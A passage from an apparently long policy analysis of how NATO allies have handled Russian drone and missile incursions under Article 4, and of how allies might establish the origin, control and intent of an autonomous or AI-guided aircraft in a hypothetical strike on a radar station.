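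When a journalist asked whether two Article 4 requests within days might look nervous, Rutte defended both, citing the number of drones in Poland and the location and duration of the flight in Estonia. He may have taken a different view in private. Three European officials anonymously told Fox News, for its report *Concerns grow over Russian incursions into NATO airspace*, that Rutte had clashed with Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, over the request and had argued that the article would lose its force if allies invoked it after every violation. One said Rutte had raised his voice. A NATO spokesperson confirmed that the two had spoken and said Rutte had supported Estonia throughout, and an Estonian government spokesman also described him as supportive. Neither denied that they had clashed in the comments Fox quoted.

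### Galați, 29 May 2026

In the early hours of 29 May 2026, a Russian drone crashed into the roof of a ten-storey block of flats in Galați, a Romanian city on the Danube close to Ukraine, and started a fire. Two people suffered minor injuries. They were the first people hurt in Romania in the war's drone incidents, according to *Russian drone targeting Ukraine crashes into Romanian apartment building* (McGrath and Dumitrache, 2026). Romania's military had tracked the drone by radar and sent up two F-16 fighters and a helicopter with permission to engage, but they did not fire.

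Within hours, Romania's defence ministry said the drone had taken part in an overnight attack on Ukraine and then gone astray. General Gheorghe Maxim, of the armed forces' joint staff, said the crash was not "an attack from Russia against Romania". President Nicușor Dan wrote that there was "no ambiguity about the author and the cause of this assault" and blamed Russia directly. Dan sounded much harsher than the general, but the two statements are compatible, because Russia had caused the crash by attacking targets close to the border, even if it had not aimed at Galați.

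Romania's foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, said that the incident was serious enough to justify invoking Article 4 and that doing so was under discussion. European Pravda's *Romanian foreign minister* (2026) also reports that she called invoking it a collective decision. The treaty lets a single ally make the request, so Țoiu may have meant a joint decision by Romania's own leaders. Romania never made the request, but the allies talked informally that day, and Rutte phoned the president and publicly promised "absolute solidarity".

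Meanwhile, on the first day and without going through the Council, Romania had obtained a statement of support and asked NATO to speed up the transfer of anti-drone equipment. The same day, after a meeting of the country's top defence council, Dan announced the closure of the Russian consulate in Constanța and declared the consul unwelcome. These steps may be why Romania saw little use in formal talks, although its government is not on record as saying so.

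Romania may also have held back because such incidents had become familiar. European Pravda reports that drone debris had landed in the country 47 times since the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Requesting emergency talks each time would have meant holding them almost every month. But the crash in Galați differed from the others because it injured people in a residential building. Since even that did not lead to a request, it is hard to say what short of deaths would have.

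### The Council of 12 August 2026

More violations followed that summer. On 30 July a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile came down at Tarnawa-Kolonia in Poland. A Polish prosecutor later said the crater indicated that the explosive had detonated. Drones also continued to enter Romania. On 12 August the ambassadors discussed these violations and other drone incidents at the regular meeting mentioned earlier, and no ally invoked Article 4.

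NATO (2026) then published a news item, less formal than the Council statement on Estonia, on its website. In its main sentence, quoted by Türkiye's Anadolu news agency (Tastan Sevinc, 2026), the allies held Russia fully responsible for violations that "are dangerous and unacceptable, and demonstrate Russia's increasing tolerance for risk".

Großwald's *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence of Russia's Increasing Tolerance for Risk* (2026) finds that this newer text describes Russia more harshly than the Estonian text did. It argues that a state whose actions "risk miscalculation" might blunder into a wider conflict, whereas a state with a growing "tolerance for risk" sees the danger and accepts it. The newer text therefore makes a stronger claim about what Russian leaders were thinking. But the paper finds it softer in form, because it came without a formal consultation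 and no longer demanded that the violations stop.

The comparison is useful but probably puts too much weight on one phrase. Diplomats drafting a short news item may not have weighed each word as they would in a Council statement, and in 2025 the allies had also used "escalatory", which is not a mild term. The phrase also falls short of an accusation of intent. A government can send missiles along a route near a border, knowing that some may stray, without wanting any of them to cross.

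Großwald also gives a structural reason for the lack of formal talks. Romanian F-16s and an Italian fighter over Latvia had by then fired under the authority that commanders received at the Ankara summit in July. As long as commanders could respond on standing authority, governments did not have to decide anything together. This explanation is plausible for drones that pilots can shoot down, but less so for a weapon that has already hit something, since the decision is then no longer whether to fire at it.

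### Three missiles in Poland, November 2026

On the morning of Friday 20 November 2026, during another large attack on Ukraine, three objects crossed into south-eastern Poland and came down near the villages of Nowy Lipowiec, Rudnik and Mołodycz. One exploded and burned in a field beside a forest, and another landed about 280 metres from an empty holiday cottage. Nobody was hurt. *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Poland's operational commander estimated that Russia had fired 72 Kh-101s at Ukraine that night.

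Polish officials at first disagreed about what had landed. On Friday the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that one object was most likely a Kh-101 missile, that the second could have been a missile too, and that the third might have been a jet-powered drone. Adevărul's *NATO convoacă o reuniune de urgență la Bruxelles* reports that the governor of the Subcarpathian province, where two of the three sites lie, described one cruise missile and two drones. On Sunday 22 November prosecutors in Lublin said that investigators had found fragments of Kh-101 missiles at all three sites (Reuters' *Three Russian missiles flew into Poland Friday, prosecutors say* (2026)). A plant in Dubna, near Moscow, had built the missiles in the last quarter of 2026, so they were at most a few weeks old.

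The prosecutors' count is the most reliable because it was based on site inspections made with the help of weapons specialists, while the earlier figures were first estimates. Defence24's *Not drones. Three Kh-101 missiles struck Poland* describes the findings site by site. The prosecutors called them preliminary, and work at Mołodycz, where officials had suspected a drone, was not yet complete. Nothing since has contradicted them, and the Associated Press was still reporting three Kh-101s on 1 December. The old count of two missiles and a drone still appeared in some places, such as Kommersant's summary of the Rapporteur newsletter.

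The extraordinary Council meeting took place on Monday 23 November, the day after the prosecutors' announcement. By then the ambassadors could know whose weapons these were and what type. The findings did not establish whether Russia had meant the missiles to enter Poland, as IBTimes UK's *Russia Sends Three Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Into Polish Airspace* (2026) points out.

The allies' leaders openly disagreed about whether the violation was intentional. Tusk said it appeared to be an intentional provocation. The missiles had come down about 35 kilometres from an exercise by troops of the "coalition of the willing", a group of countries preparing for a possible post-war mission in Ukraine, and Tusk said this did not look like a coincidence. US President Donald Trump had spoken of accidental incursions, according to Dnews, and Tusk publicly answered him. The Kremlin denied the accusations. The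 location lends some support to Tusk's view, but three stray missiles out of dozens could also have landed there by accident, since south-eastern Poland borders western Ukraine.

UNN reported before the meeting that Poland did not expect a joint communiqué, and none appeared. NATO's spokesperson instead posted a short statement, which Enikos reproduces in full, holding Russia responsible and expressing full solidarity with Poland. It did not mention intent or a pattern of behaviour, or demand that Russia stop. Poland's prime minister and the US president took opposite views on whether the missiles were deliberate, so allies would have found it very hard to agree on a sentence about intent.

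Poland's reason for not invoking Article 4 is less clear. Its deputy defence minister said invoking it was unnecessary, but Kommersant reports that Warsaw had planned to do so and then settled for an extraordinary meeting. Both accounts could be true if Poland learned in advance that it would get the same meeting, and much the same result, without a formal request.

### Why governments do not ask

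Rutte's office reportedly advised allies in November 2026 to use Article 4 sparingly so that it keeps its meaning. The sources for this are anonymous, but the advice matches what Fox's sources say Rutte told Michal 14 months earlier. If Rutte held this view in 2025, a year of further violations gave him more reason to hold it.

Allies have rarely invoked Article 4. Fox counted nine invocations between 1949 and the autumn of 2025, five of them by Türkiye, according to the analyst Bob Deen, quoted by AP. The concern is that a lower threshold would lead to too many requests. With drones entering Romania almost every month and others entering Poland and the Baltic states, a rule of always asking for talks would produce a constant series of emergency sessions, most of them with nothing new to decide. Giedrimas Jeglinskas, a Lithuanian member of parliament and former NATO official, told Fox that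 invoking the article every week would only make allies look weaker, because they were not able to respond properly to what Russia was doing.

Jeglinskas was pointing to a second reason for restraint, that people expect a formal request to lead to a response. *NATO rät Mitgliedstaaten zu Zurückhaltung bei Krisenkonsultationen*, published by the Austrian site Unser Mitteleuropa, reports that a diplomat quoted in the same newsletter said an invocation puts the alliance under pressure to propose a solution or speak publicly. The site is a weak source, but its version is more credible than the Russian one discussed earlier, which presented the pressure as an obligation. It also agrees with an Associated Press explainer in Newsday, which notes that invoking the article encourages allies to react. If they then fail to react, the formal request has drawn attention to the failure.

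Uncertainty about the United States makes that outcome more likely. On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that some European allies were holding back from invoking Article 4 because they did not know how much support Washington would give them, according to Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4*. In autumn 2025 Trump said that NATO states should shoot down Russian aircraft that entered their territory, but a year later he was describing incursions as accidents. A government considering a request could not be sure which position the American ambassador would take.

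A meeting of NATO foreign ministers in Brussels the same day suggested how a formal session might have gone. Officials had considered a joint statement condemning Russian activities but dropped the idea before drafting began, according to BolNews' *NATO Divided Over Russia Threats Amid Brussels Talks*. Some allies feared that a public accusation would raise tensions, and Washington was reportedly reluctant to endorse wording that might complicate its peace talks. ERR's *Politico*, the Estonian public broadcaster's summary of an article from that outlet, reports that an attempt at a strong text failed. The accounts differ on how far the drafting got, but in both the ministers issued no joint statement. The ministers were also divided over a Polish proposal to shoot down missiles above Ukraine. By invoking Article 4 that week, Poland would have risked making these disagreements more visible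 to Russia.

### The case for asking

Governments closest to Russia worry more about what Moscow will conclude from restraint. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said at the December meeting that doing nothing would show Russia that it could do as it liked. He also said that the allies should not provoke Moscow, and that the aim was to make reckless Russian behaviour less likely. Three NATO diplomats told Politico that Moscow could take fear of escalation as a sign that it can continue. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, wanted the allies to set clear red lines and to tell their own citizens more directly that Russia was attacking them.

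Before the Polish and Estonian requests, Benjamin Schmitt, an energy policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued at a panel in London that European governments were too reluctant to invoke Article 4. He said that invoking it would show the public that leaders took the threat seriously and would send a united message to Moscow and Beijing. A NATO official told Army Technology, which reported on the panel, that invoking the article can send a signal and may act as a deterrent.

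In October 2012, Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians, and Türkiye requested consultations under Article 4. According to NATO's list of past consultations, Türkiye asked for Patriot missiles on 21 November and the allies agreed. This practical help required a separate request seven weeks after the first, but Türkiye had already raised the problem with all the allies in the earlier consultation.

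The two requests for Article 4 talks since 2025, by Poland and Estonia, are too few to show whether asking deters Russia or whether holding back leads to more incursions. Russian jets entered Estonian airspace nine days after Poland's request, and drones continued to cross borders after Estonia's. Violations also continued when allies did not invoke the article. The war, the air defences and the weapons all changed over the same period, which makes any effect harder to isolate.

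Violations that may be accidents are also hard to deter. If a missile strays because its guidance system is faulty, a threat can only persuade the people who launch missiles to take more care, for instance by planning routes farther from the border. Budrys's aim of making recklessness less likely is therefore more realistic than a general hope of deterrence, since it could be achieved whether or not Russia intended any particular violation.

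Asking for talks also has a value that does not depend on Russia, because it lets an ally compare its evidence with that of others before governments settle on their positions. Critics of frequent invocation mostly discuss the signal it sends, and they may well be right about that. They say less about the exchange of information, which the treaty requires of allies. Allies can exchange the same information with less drama at a regular meeting like the one in August, or an extraordinary one like November's, and this may be the best argument for leaving the article unused.

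### How the wording compares

The Council's public language changed less than the incidents did. Galați does not appear in the table because no Council text followed it.

| Meeting | Form of the public text | Description of the violation | Responsibility | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025, drones in Poland | Remarks by the Secretary General | "Reckless"; "Stop violating Allied airspace" | Russia named | Left open in answer to a question |
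| 23 September 2025, jets in Estonia | Formal Council statement | "Dangerous", "escalatory"; "They must stop" | Russia, in full | Not mentioned |
| 12 August 2026, Poland and Romania | News item | "Dangerous and unacceptable"; growing "tolerance for risk" | Russia, in full | Not mentioned, though the wording implies that Russia accepted the danger |
| 23 November 2026, missiles in Poland | Spokesperson's statement | "Dangerous" | Russia, in full | Not mentioned |

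The allies blamed Russia every time but never called a violation deliberate, even when the ally concerned did. They used the phrase "full responsibility" for piloted jets, drones and cruise missiles alike. The advantage of this consistency is that a text that makes no claim about intent will not need correcting when investigators learn more. In November 2026, for example, the change from two missiles and a drone to three missiles would not have required any change to the text. The disadvantage is that Russia receives nearly the same message for a mistake as for a provocation, so it has little reason to help establish which it was.

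Both demands that Russia stop came in September 2025. Rutte told President Vladimir Putin to stop violating allied airspace after the drones entered Poland, and the allies made a similar demand in their statement on Estonia. The 2026 texts contain no such demand, but they were less formal than the statement on Estonia and may have had less room for one, so the omission does not necessarily show a loss of resolve. The failure to agree on any statement in December is better evidence that the allies had grown more divided, although by then they were considering a wider set of Russian activities, including attacks on shipping and an alleged assassination plot.

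### What carries over to a machine said to be out of control

In the radar station case, the allies could hold the neighbour fully responsible for its aircraft on the first day, as they did with Russia, without deciding whether it had lost control. Ownership would be even easier to establish than it was with Russia, since the neighbour has admitted the aircraft was its own. Rutte's argument about incompetence would also apply, and would justify better defences along that border whatever investigators found.

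The word "reckless" would be harder to justify. In the Polish and Romanian cases, Russia was firing large numbers of weapons at targets near an allied border, in a war that the allies already condemned. The danger was obvious and Russia accepted it. The neighbour in the invented example was holding an exercise, which states do all the time. To call it reckless, the allies would need to know how it ran the exercise, such as whether it flew armed aircraft close to the border or had a reliable way to bring one down if the radio link failed. If this was the first such incident, they also couldn't point to a pattern, as Rutte did when he said the drones over Poland were not an isolated case.

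The neighbour's admission has no close parallel either. Russia said that it had not meant to hit Poland, denied that its drones could have reached the country and denied that its jets had entered Estonia, but it never said that one of its weapons had stopped obeying commands. The closest case is a warning from Belarus, which alerted Poland and Lithuania as the drones approached in September 2025. DiCarlo told the Security Council that the Polish military had confirmed the warning, and the Belarusian delegate said that it had helped Poland respond quickly. It did little to improve relations between the two governments. Poland still called the incursion deliberate, and the same delegate complained that Poland had closed the land border. Belarus was warning about another country's drones, and Warsaw had little trust in it as Russia's ally, so a neighbour on better terms might do better. But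 a government that reports a runaway weapon cannot count on its neighbour to believe the rest of its account.

The first reports to reach the Council could also be wrong. Poland needed two days to establish that a suspected drone was a cruise missile, even though the debris was on its own soil and its specialists knew that type of weapon. Identifying the type of aircraft that hit the radar station would be easier, because the owner could name it. Finding out what the aircraft's software had done would probably take much longer than two days, and the first Council meeting would almost certainly be over by then.

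None of the 2025 and 2026 incursions described here killed anyone on allied soil or destroyed a military installation, whereas the strike on the radar station did both. Turkey's request of October 2012 is the closer precedent for an attack that kills people, and it suggests that the ally would ask for Article 4 consultations at once, even if it had been advised to use the article sparingly. The choice of target would also make the neighbour's account harder to accept than Russia's was at Galați. A drone that hits a block of flats near a war zone looks lost, and a Romanian general said within hours that it was not an attack on his country. Few generals would say the same about an aircraft that crossed a peaceful border and struck a radar station.

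## Finding out whose machine it was, who controlled it and whether it was meant

After the strike on the radar station, the allies would need to establish whose aircraft it was (origin), who or what was directing it when it struck (control), and whether anyone wanted it to hit that target (intent). A pilot, a stored flight plan, the aircraft's own software or an intruder could have been in control. Diplomats use the single word "attribution" for all three questions, which makes it easy to mistake an answer about origin for an answer about intent. In the invented example, the neighbour has settled origin by admitting that the aircraft was its own. It has also given an answer about control that nobody else can yet check.

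Investigators usually establish first where the aircraft came from. They can trace serial numbers and parts in the wreckage, and radar tracks lead back towards a launch site. Finding out who controlled it takes longer because the evidence is inside the machine or held by the operator. An aerial in the wreckage shows that someone could have sent the aircraft orders. Intercepted radio traffic may show that someone did send them, but not that the aircraft received them. If the onboard computer survives, it may hold the flight plan and target list. The operator's command logs record what the crew sent and when.

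Intent depends on what people decided, so the best evidence is an intercepted order or a source inside the government concerned. A NATO member that has either may refuse to share it with the other 31. Governments without such evidence have to infer intent from the weapon's route, its target and earlier incidents.

### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile exploded at a grain-drying plant in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border, killing two workers. That evening President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russian missiles had hit Poland, and Poland's foreign ministry called the missile Russian-made. But both armies were using the S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence system, so either could have fired a Russian-made missile.

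The Council met the next day. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said afterwards that the missile was probably Ukrainian, fired at Russian cruise missiles, and that nothing indicated a deliberate attack (NATO, 2022). The missile's probable origin almost settled the question of intent, since Ukraine was defending itself and had no evident reason to hit Poland. If the missile had been Russian, the allies would still have had to ask whether Russia had aimed at Poland. Stoltenberg still held Russia ultimately responsible because it was waging the war.

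Polish experts took another ten months to report. They ruled out a Russian launch partly because Russian batteries, even in Belarus, would have been at least 150 kilometres away, too far for this type of missile, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Media* (2023). The missile should have destroyed itself at a certain height, and the experts did not know why it had failed to. Their opinion remains secret, but Poland's justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, called it "unequivocal" in September 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Says Missile That Killed 2 in 2022 Was Ukrainian* (2023).

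Ukraine has never confirmed that the missile was its own. *Ukraińcy sparaliżowali śledztwo ws. Przewodowa. Nasze wnioski „wpadają w czarną dziurę”*, a Polish radio report from RMF24, says that prosecutors suspended the case almost three years ago because Ukraine did not cooperate. They still send requests for legal help every few months, but one investigator said the requests fall into a black hole. Poland had not been especially open either. It let Ukrainian representatives see the site and the debris but gave them no formal part in the inquiry, according to *Śledztwo w sprawie rakiety, która zabiła dwóch Polaków* in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita.

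The allies have good evidence of who launched the missile but still do not know what went wrong with it. The launching unit's records might explain that, but Ukraine had little to gain by releasing them once NATO had said Ukraine was not at fault. A neighbour whose aircraft had destroyed a radar station would have a much stronger motive to release its records, at least if they supported its account.

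### The drone in Zagreb

Investigators explained how a drone crashed in Zagreb in 2022, but they did not publicly establish who had sent it. On 10 March, the Tu-141, a Soviet-era reconnaissance drone weighing about six tons, flew from the direction of Ukraine across Romania and Hungary into Croatia. It crashed near a student dormitory in the capital, damaging dozens of parked cars but injuring nobody.

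Stoltenberg said at first that the drone was unarmed. A month later, Croatian investigators said that it had carried a bomb. According to *Prosecutor's office* (2022), a report by the Croatian news agency Hina, they had found 47 pieces of shrapnel and a bomb fuse with Cyrillic markings, but the explosive had decomposed so completely that they could not identify it. They also concluded that the drone had begun an automatic landing and then fallen because its main parachute was not properly connected. The crash had damaged the flight recorder too badly for anyone to recover its data.

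Radar showed the direction the drone had come from but not who had launched it. The paint on one wing was a better clue, a red star with traces of yellow and blue added later. *Investigators* (Bandic, 2022) reports that the investigators thought Ukraine the likelier owner for this reason, though they were not certain, and that Ukraine and Russia both denied launching the drone. One would expect to find a red star under newer Ukrainian colours on an old Soviet aircraft that Ukraine had put back into service. Someone could have painted the wing to mislead, but that seems an odd precaution to take with an aircraft carrying a bomb.

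The investigators would not name the drone's intended target either (Reuters, *Soviet-era drone that crashed in Croatia carried aerial bomb, experts say*, 2022). One theory in the Croatian press was that someone had entered Jarun, the district of Zagreb where the drone fell, instead of Yarun, a place in Ukraine. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, the drone correctly followed a mistaken instruction until its parachute failed.

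### Answers that governments keep secret

Governments may know more about the Zagreb drone than they have said. In November 2022 Croatia's defence minister told parliament that the NATO states whose territory the drone had crossed had made its operator's identity a state secret. An ally can therefore establish who operated a drone, and perhaps tell the Council, without making the answer public.

Poland has also kept much of what it knows about the drones of September 2025 secret. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* reports that prosecutors eventually counted more than 30 drones in 27 places, well above the 19 violations the authorities first announced. They used flight tracks to trace the launches to mobile platforms in three Russian regions and in Russian-occupied territory, but closed the case because they could not identify the person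 who ordered and directed the flights. Closing the case does not weaken the finding that the drones were Russian, because a criminal court needs a named suspect, while a council only needs to know which government to hold responsible.

The part of the file that deals with intent is classified, but Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators lean towards the view that Russia sent the drones to test Polish procedures and to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. Most of the drones carried no explosives, which fits a test, but Russia also uses unarmed drones of this type as decoys in raids on Ukraine. Some contained SIM cards from Polish mobile networks, which could have let an operator follow or steer them over Poland. The cards suggest planning, although a Ukrainian website had reported similar finds in drones deep inside Ukraine two months earlier. Ukrainian analysts think those earlier flights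 were rehearsals, but the finds could equally mean that Russia fitted such cards routinely.

The newspaper also established that a missile fired at a drone by a Dutch F-35 pilot had destroyed the house in Wyryki, which early accounts had listed among the damage from the incursion. A separate inquiry found that the pilot had acted within the rules. After the radar station strike, investigators would similarly have to check whether the explosion came from the aircraft or from a missile fired to stop it.

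### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In 2026 Ukrainian drones repeatedly entered Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, along routes close to the three countries' borders, and Russian jamming and spoofing of navigation signals apparently sent the drones off course. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) lists 12 incidents in Latvia, seven in Lithuania and five in Estonia from the start of 2025 to 21 May 2026, at least 15 of them in 2026. The count includes Russian drones and some of unknown origin. It is probably too low, because the authorities did not always say how many aircraft had crossed the border.

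On 7 May several drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one came down at an oil depot in Rēzekne. The dispute over Latvia's weak air defences brought down its government. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, about 15 minutes after it crossed from Russia. This was the first time NATO's Baltic air mission had fired a missile in the alliance's defence. *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (Hallam, 2026) reports that, according to the Estonian military, Russia had been jamming and spoofing heavily at the time. *Latvia* (Hubenko, 2026) reports that a French Rafale shot down a drone over eastern Latvia on 8 June. An Italian Eurofighter shot down another on 14 August.

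The drone over Estonia flew in from Russia, so an officer judging only by the radar track would have blamed the wrong country. Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) found that Ukraine and the Baltic governments agreed in most of the Baltic cases that the drones were Ukrainian. Ukraine's foreign ministry apologised to Estonia on the day of the shoot-down. The Baltic governments broadly accepted Ukraine's explanation, probably because they already trusted Kyiv and could detect the jamming for themselves. The neighbour in the radar station case might have neither that trust nor a way to check the explanation for itself.

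The August shoot-down shows that officials may name a cause before they know a drone's origin. While the origin was still unclear, Latvian authorities said that Russian electronic warfare had brought the drone into their airspace (Connor, 2026, *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*). Receivers on the ground can pick up jamming across a whole region, but identifying a drone usually requires finding its wreckage. Jamming in the area does not prove that it diverted a particular drone, so the Latvian statement was a reasonable inference that still needed checking.

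Governments also dispute whether Russia meant to send the drones into NATO territory. Interference that protects a port will push some drones over a nearby border even if nobody intends it. Ukraine's foreign ministry told Reuters that it had intelligence showing deliberate diversion, and an adviser to Lithuania's president thought this possible. A senior Swedish military source said instead that Ukraine was deliberately flying close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire towards NATO. Ukraine denied this. Both accounts could be true, since Ukraine could have chosen a risky route and Russia could have exploited it.

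A Ukrainian military source said that an investigation was under way into how Russia was diverting the drones. Recordings of the false signals would also help determine intent. Signals that merely confused the drones would fit well with port defence, but signals that steadily led one drone after another west would be hard to explain that way.

Russia accused the Baltic states of planning to let Ukraine launch drones from their territory, and threatened to fire back. Latvia's envoy to the UN called this "pure fiction". An ally with a stray drone in its airspace may therefore need evidence of where it came from, both to accuse another state and to answer accusations against itself.

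### How investigators read the Zaporizhzhia drone

Investigators have been able to examine the inside of one type of drone that chooses its own target in unusual detail. On 6 July 2026 about half a dozen small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, but one hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people who were sheltering, killing three. The New York Times published the investigators' findings on 24 August, and other outlets have retold them.

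Ukrainian air defence officials had noticed that none of the drones was transmitting. The Hindustan Times reports that the drones carried video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Russia also controls drones through fibre-optic cables, which give off no radio signal, so radio silence alone would not have shown that nobody was flying them. But a cable-controlled drone carries a spool that investigators can look for.

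The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia that sells from $249 and can run image recognition software. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian retelling, reports that Ukrainian commanders inferred from this module and the missing antennas that AI was guiding the drones, and that investigators later confirmed it. The module alone would have been weak evidence, because the same computer can steer a drone by comparing the ground with stored images, or keep it locked on to a target that a person has chosen. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators have linked the computer to three other Russian weapons.

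The stored data was much better evidence. The module was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code specifying which kinds of object the drone should attack. They concluded that it had most likely been looking for the petrol station's propane tanks.

Published accounts differ over which drone supplied this evidence. Tom's Hardware says that investigators recovered modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that they found them in the wreckage of other Russian drones. ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster's news channel, reports that the fatal drone itself survived in unexpectedly good condition. If the readable module came from a different aircraft, investigators were assuming that the fatal one ran the same software,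 which is a fair assumption for drones launched together. Even a module from the fatal drone would show only what the software had been trained to attack, which may differ from what it selected that day. None of these accounts describes a log of the drone's decisions in flight.

If the module had been encrypted or destroyed, investigators could still have known that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but not whether it was searching for propane tanks or flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. They would also have lost the list of targets, their best evidence of intent. Without it, the block of flats might have looked like the target rather than an obstacle the drone had failed to clear.

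An alliance cannot count on finding a readable module again. Armed forces may encrypt their software simply to stop an enemy from copying it, so encryption in the aircraft that hit the radar station would not be a sign of guilt. The explosion might also destroy the computer. The Hindustan Times points out that such evidence is likely to come only from wreckage after a strike.

### When the owner does not know either

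The owner of an autonomous weapon may not know why it hit a radar station, whereas if a pilot flies a drone into one, somebody knows why, even if that person lies. The weapon's crew may have lost contact before the strike, and a learned system does not store its reasons in a form people can read. The code at Zaporizhzhia named kinds of object, but such software classifies a particular shape as a propane tank using a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and reading those numbers would not explain a mistake.

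Engineers could try to reproduce the mistake instead. They would load the same version of the software, feed it the camera and sensor data recorded during the flight, and see what it identified as a target. Then they could change the inputs one at a time, for instance by removing the radar's signal, to find out what had triggered the attack. This only works if the recording exists, and it might take weeks. Until then, the neighbour's ministers could tell the allies only that they did not know.

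The evidence would also be divided between two governments that distrust each other. The ally would have the wreckage and its radar and radio recordings. The neighbour would have the software, the mission file, the maintenance records and the command logs, and only those logs could fully show what its crew had tried to do. Each side would have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence, because the logs might reveal how the neighbour communicates with its weapons, and the recordings might reveal how much of that communication the ally can intercept. Without a prior agreement on sharing logs, the neighbour would have to decide what to release in the middle of a crisis.

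Logs are also more useful for some questions than for others. If they show that the crew sent a recall order and received no reply, that is equally consistent with a dead radio and with jamming. If the aircraft acknowledged the order and flew on, a software error or an intruder is more likely. If the crew sent nothing for 20 minutes after the aircraft crossed the border, the neighbour would need to explain the delay, though its crew may only have been slow to notice.

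### Putting numbers on a claim of lost control

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the neighbour's claim should change the allies' minds. Suppose that, before hearing the claim, the allies think there is a 20 percent chance that the neighbour ordered the strike, a 60 percent chance of a fault and a 20 percent chance of outside interference. "Fault" here includes a wrong instruction and unintended behaviour by a learned system, and "interference" includes jamming and hijacking.

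The next step is to ask how likely the neighbour would be to claim lost control under each explanation. If it had ordered the strike, it might make the claim half the time, since it could also deny everything or try to justify the attack. If there had been a fault, the likelihood might be 0.7, because even an innocent government may be too embarrassed or too confused to say so within the hour. For interference it might be 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the allies multiply each starting probability by its likelihood and divide by the total:

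P(deliberate, given the claim) = (0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.6) = 0.10 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.16

The claim lowers the chance that the strike was deliberate only from 20 to about 16 percent, because a guilty government is almost as likely to make it as an innocent one.

Now suppose the neighbour hands over logs showing repeated recall commands. The allies might put the likelihood of such logs at 0.8 after a fault, 0.6 after interference and 0.05 after a deliberate strike. The last figure is above zero because a government could try to recall an aircraft that one of its own officers had sent without permission. With these figures, the chance that the strike was deliberate falls to about 1 percent.

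That result depends on the logs being genuine. A government that had planned both the strike and its excuse would probably have prepared the logs too. If the allies think a guilty neighbour would have an even chance of producing convincing logs, the 0.05 becomes 0.5, and the probability of a deliberate strike is about 11 percent.

| Explanation | At the start | After the claim | After logs, if forgery is very unlikely | After logs, if a guilty owner could produce them half the time |
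|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate strike | 20% | 16% | 1% | 11% |
| Fault | 60% | 66% | 81% | 73% |
| Interference | 20% | 19% | 17% | 16% |

(Rounding means that not every column adds up to 100.)

If that likelihood rises to about 0.76, the logs make no difference. Above that, they slightly increase suspicion, because a guilty neighbour would then be more likely than an innocent one to have perfect records ready.

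Forgery matters even more in a council that needs consensus, because allies will start from different estimates. A government that has long distrusted the neighbour might start with a 60 percent chance that the strike was deliberate, and divide the rest between fault and interference in the same proportions as before. After the claim, its estimate is still 53 percent. If it trusts the logs, its estimate falls to 7 percent, close enough to the others' 1 percent for all of them to agree on a text. If a guilty owner could produce such logs half the time, the distrustful government's estimate is 42 percent and the others' is 11, and both are reasonable.

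Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that an attacker might use AI to spread disinformation that hides who was responsible, though they cite no actual case. An attacker could plausibly use AI to fake convincing logs, since software that can write thousands of consistent entries removes much of the labour.

The ally has some protection, because a forger would not know everything the ally had collected. If the aircraft's memory survived, investigators could compare the commands it received with those in the logs. The ally's own receivers may have picked up the recall signal, or picked up nothing at the times when the logs show the crew sending it. A neighbour could still stage a recall by transmitting orders it knew the aircraft would not obey, but it would have to do so during the flight, which requires more planning than editing a file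 afterwards.

The claim and the logs come from the same government, so the logs are not independent evidence, and the allies must judge how likely they are given that the government has already made the claim. The result also depends heavily on the starting figures, and the choice of a radar station as the target might well justify more than 20 percent. The calculation can still help ambassadors see whether they disagree about the neighbour or about the logs, and more evidence about the logs is probably easier to get.

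### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The North Atlantic Council can make a decision that depends on evidence it does not yet have. On 12 September 2001, the allies agreed that Article 5 would cover the previous day's attack on the United States "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad" (NATO, *Statement by the North Atlantic Council*, 2001). NATO says the decision took six hours.

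To meet the condition, the allies had to show only that someone had directed the attack from outside the United States. They did not have to name the attackers or show that a government had sent them. On 2 October Frank Taylor, the US State Department's coordinator for counter-terrorism, gave the Council a classified briefing. According to NATO, Secretary General George Robertson then announced that the facts were "clear and compelling" and that the condition had been met. *Nato now convinced of Bin Laden's guilt* (Black, 2001) reports that participants admitted there was no single "smoking gun". NATO's *Statement to the Press* (2001) shows that the United States asked for specific help only after Robertson's announcement.

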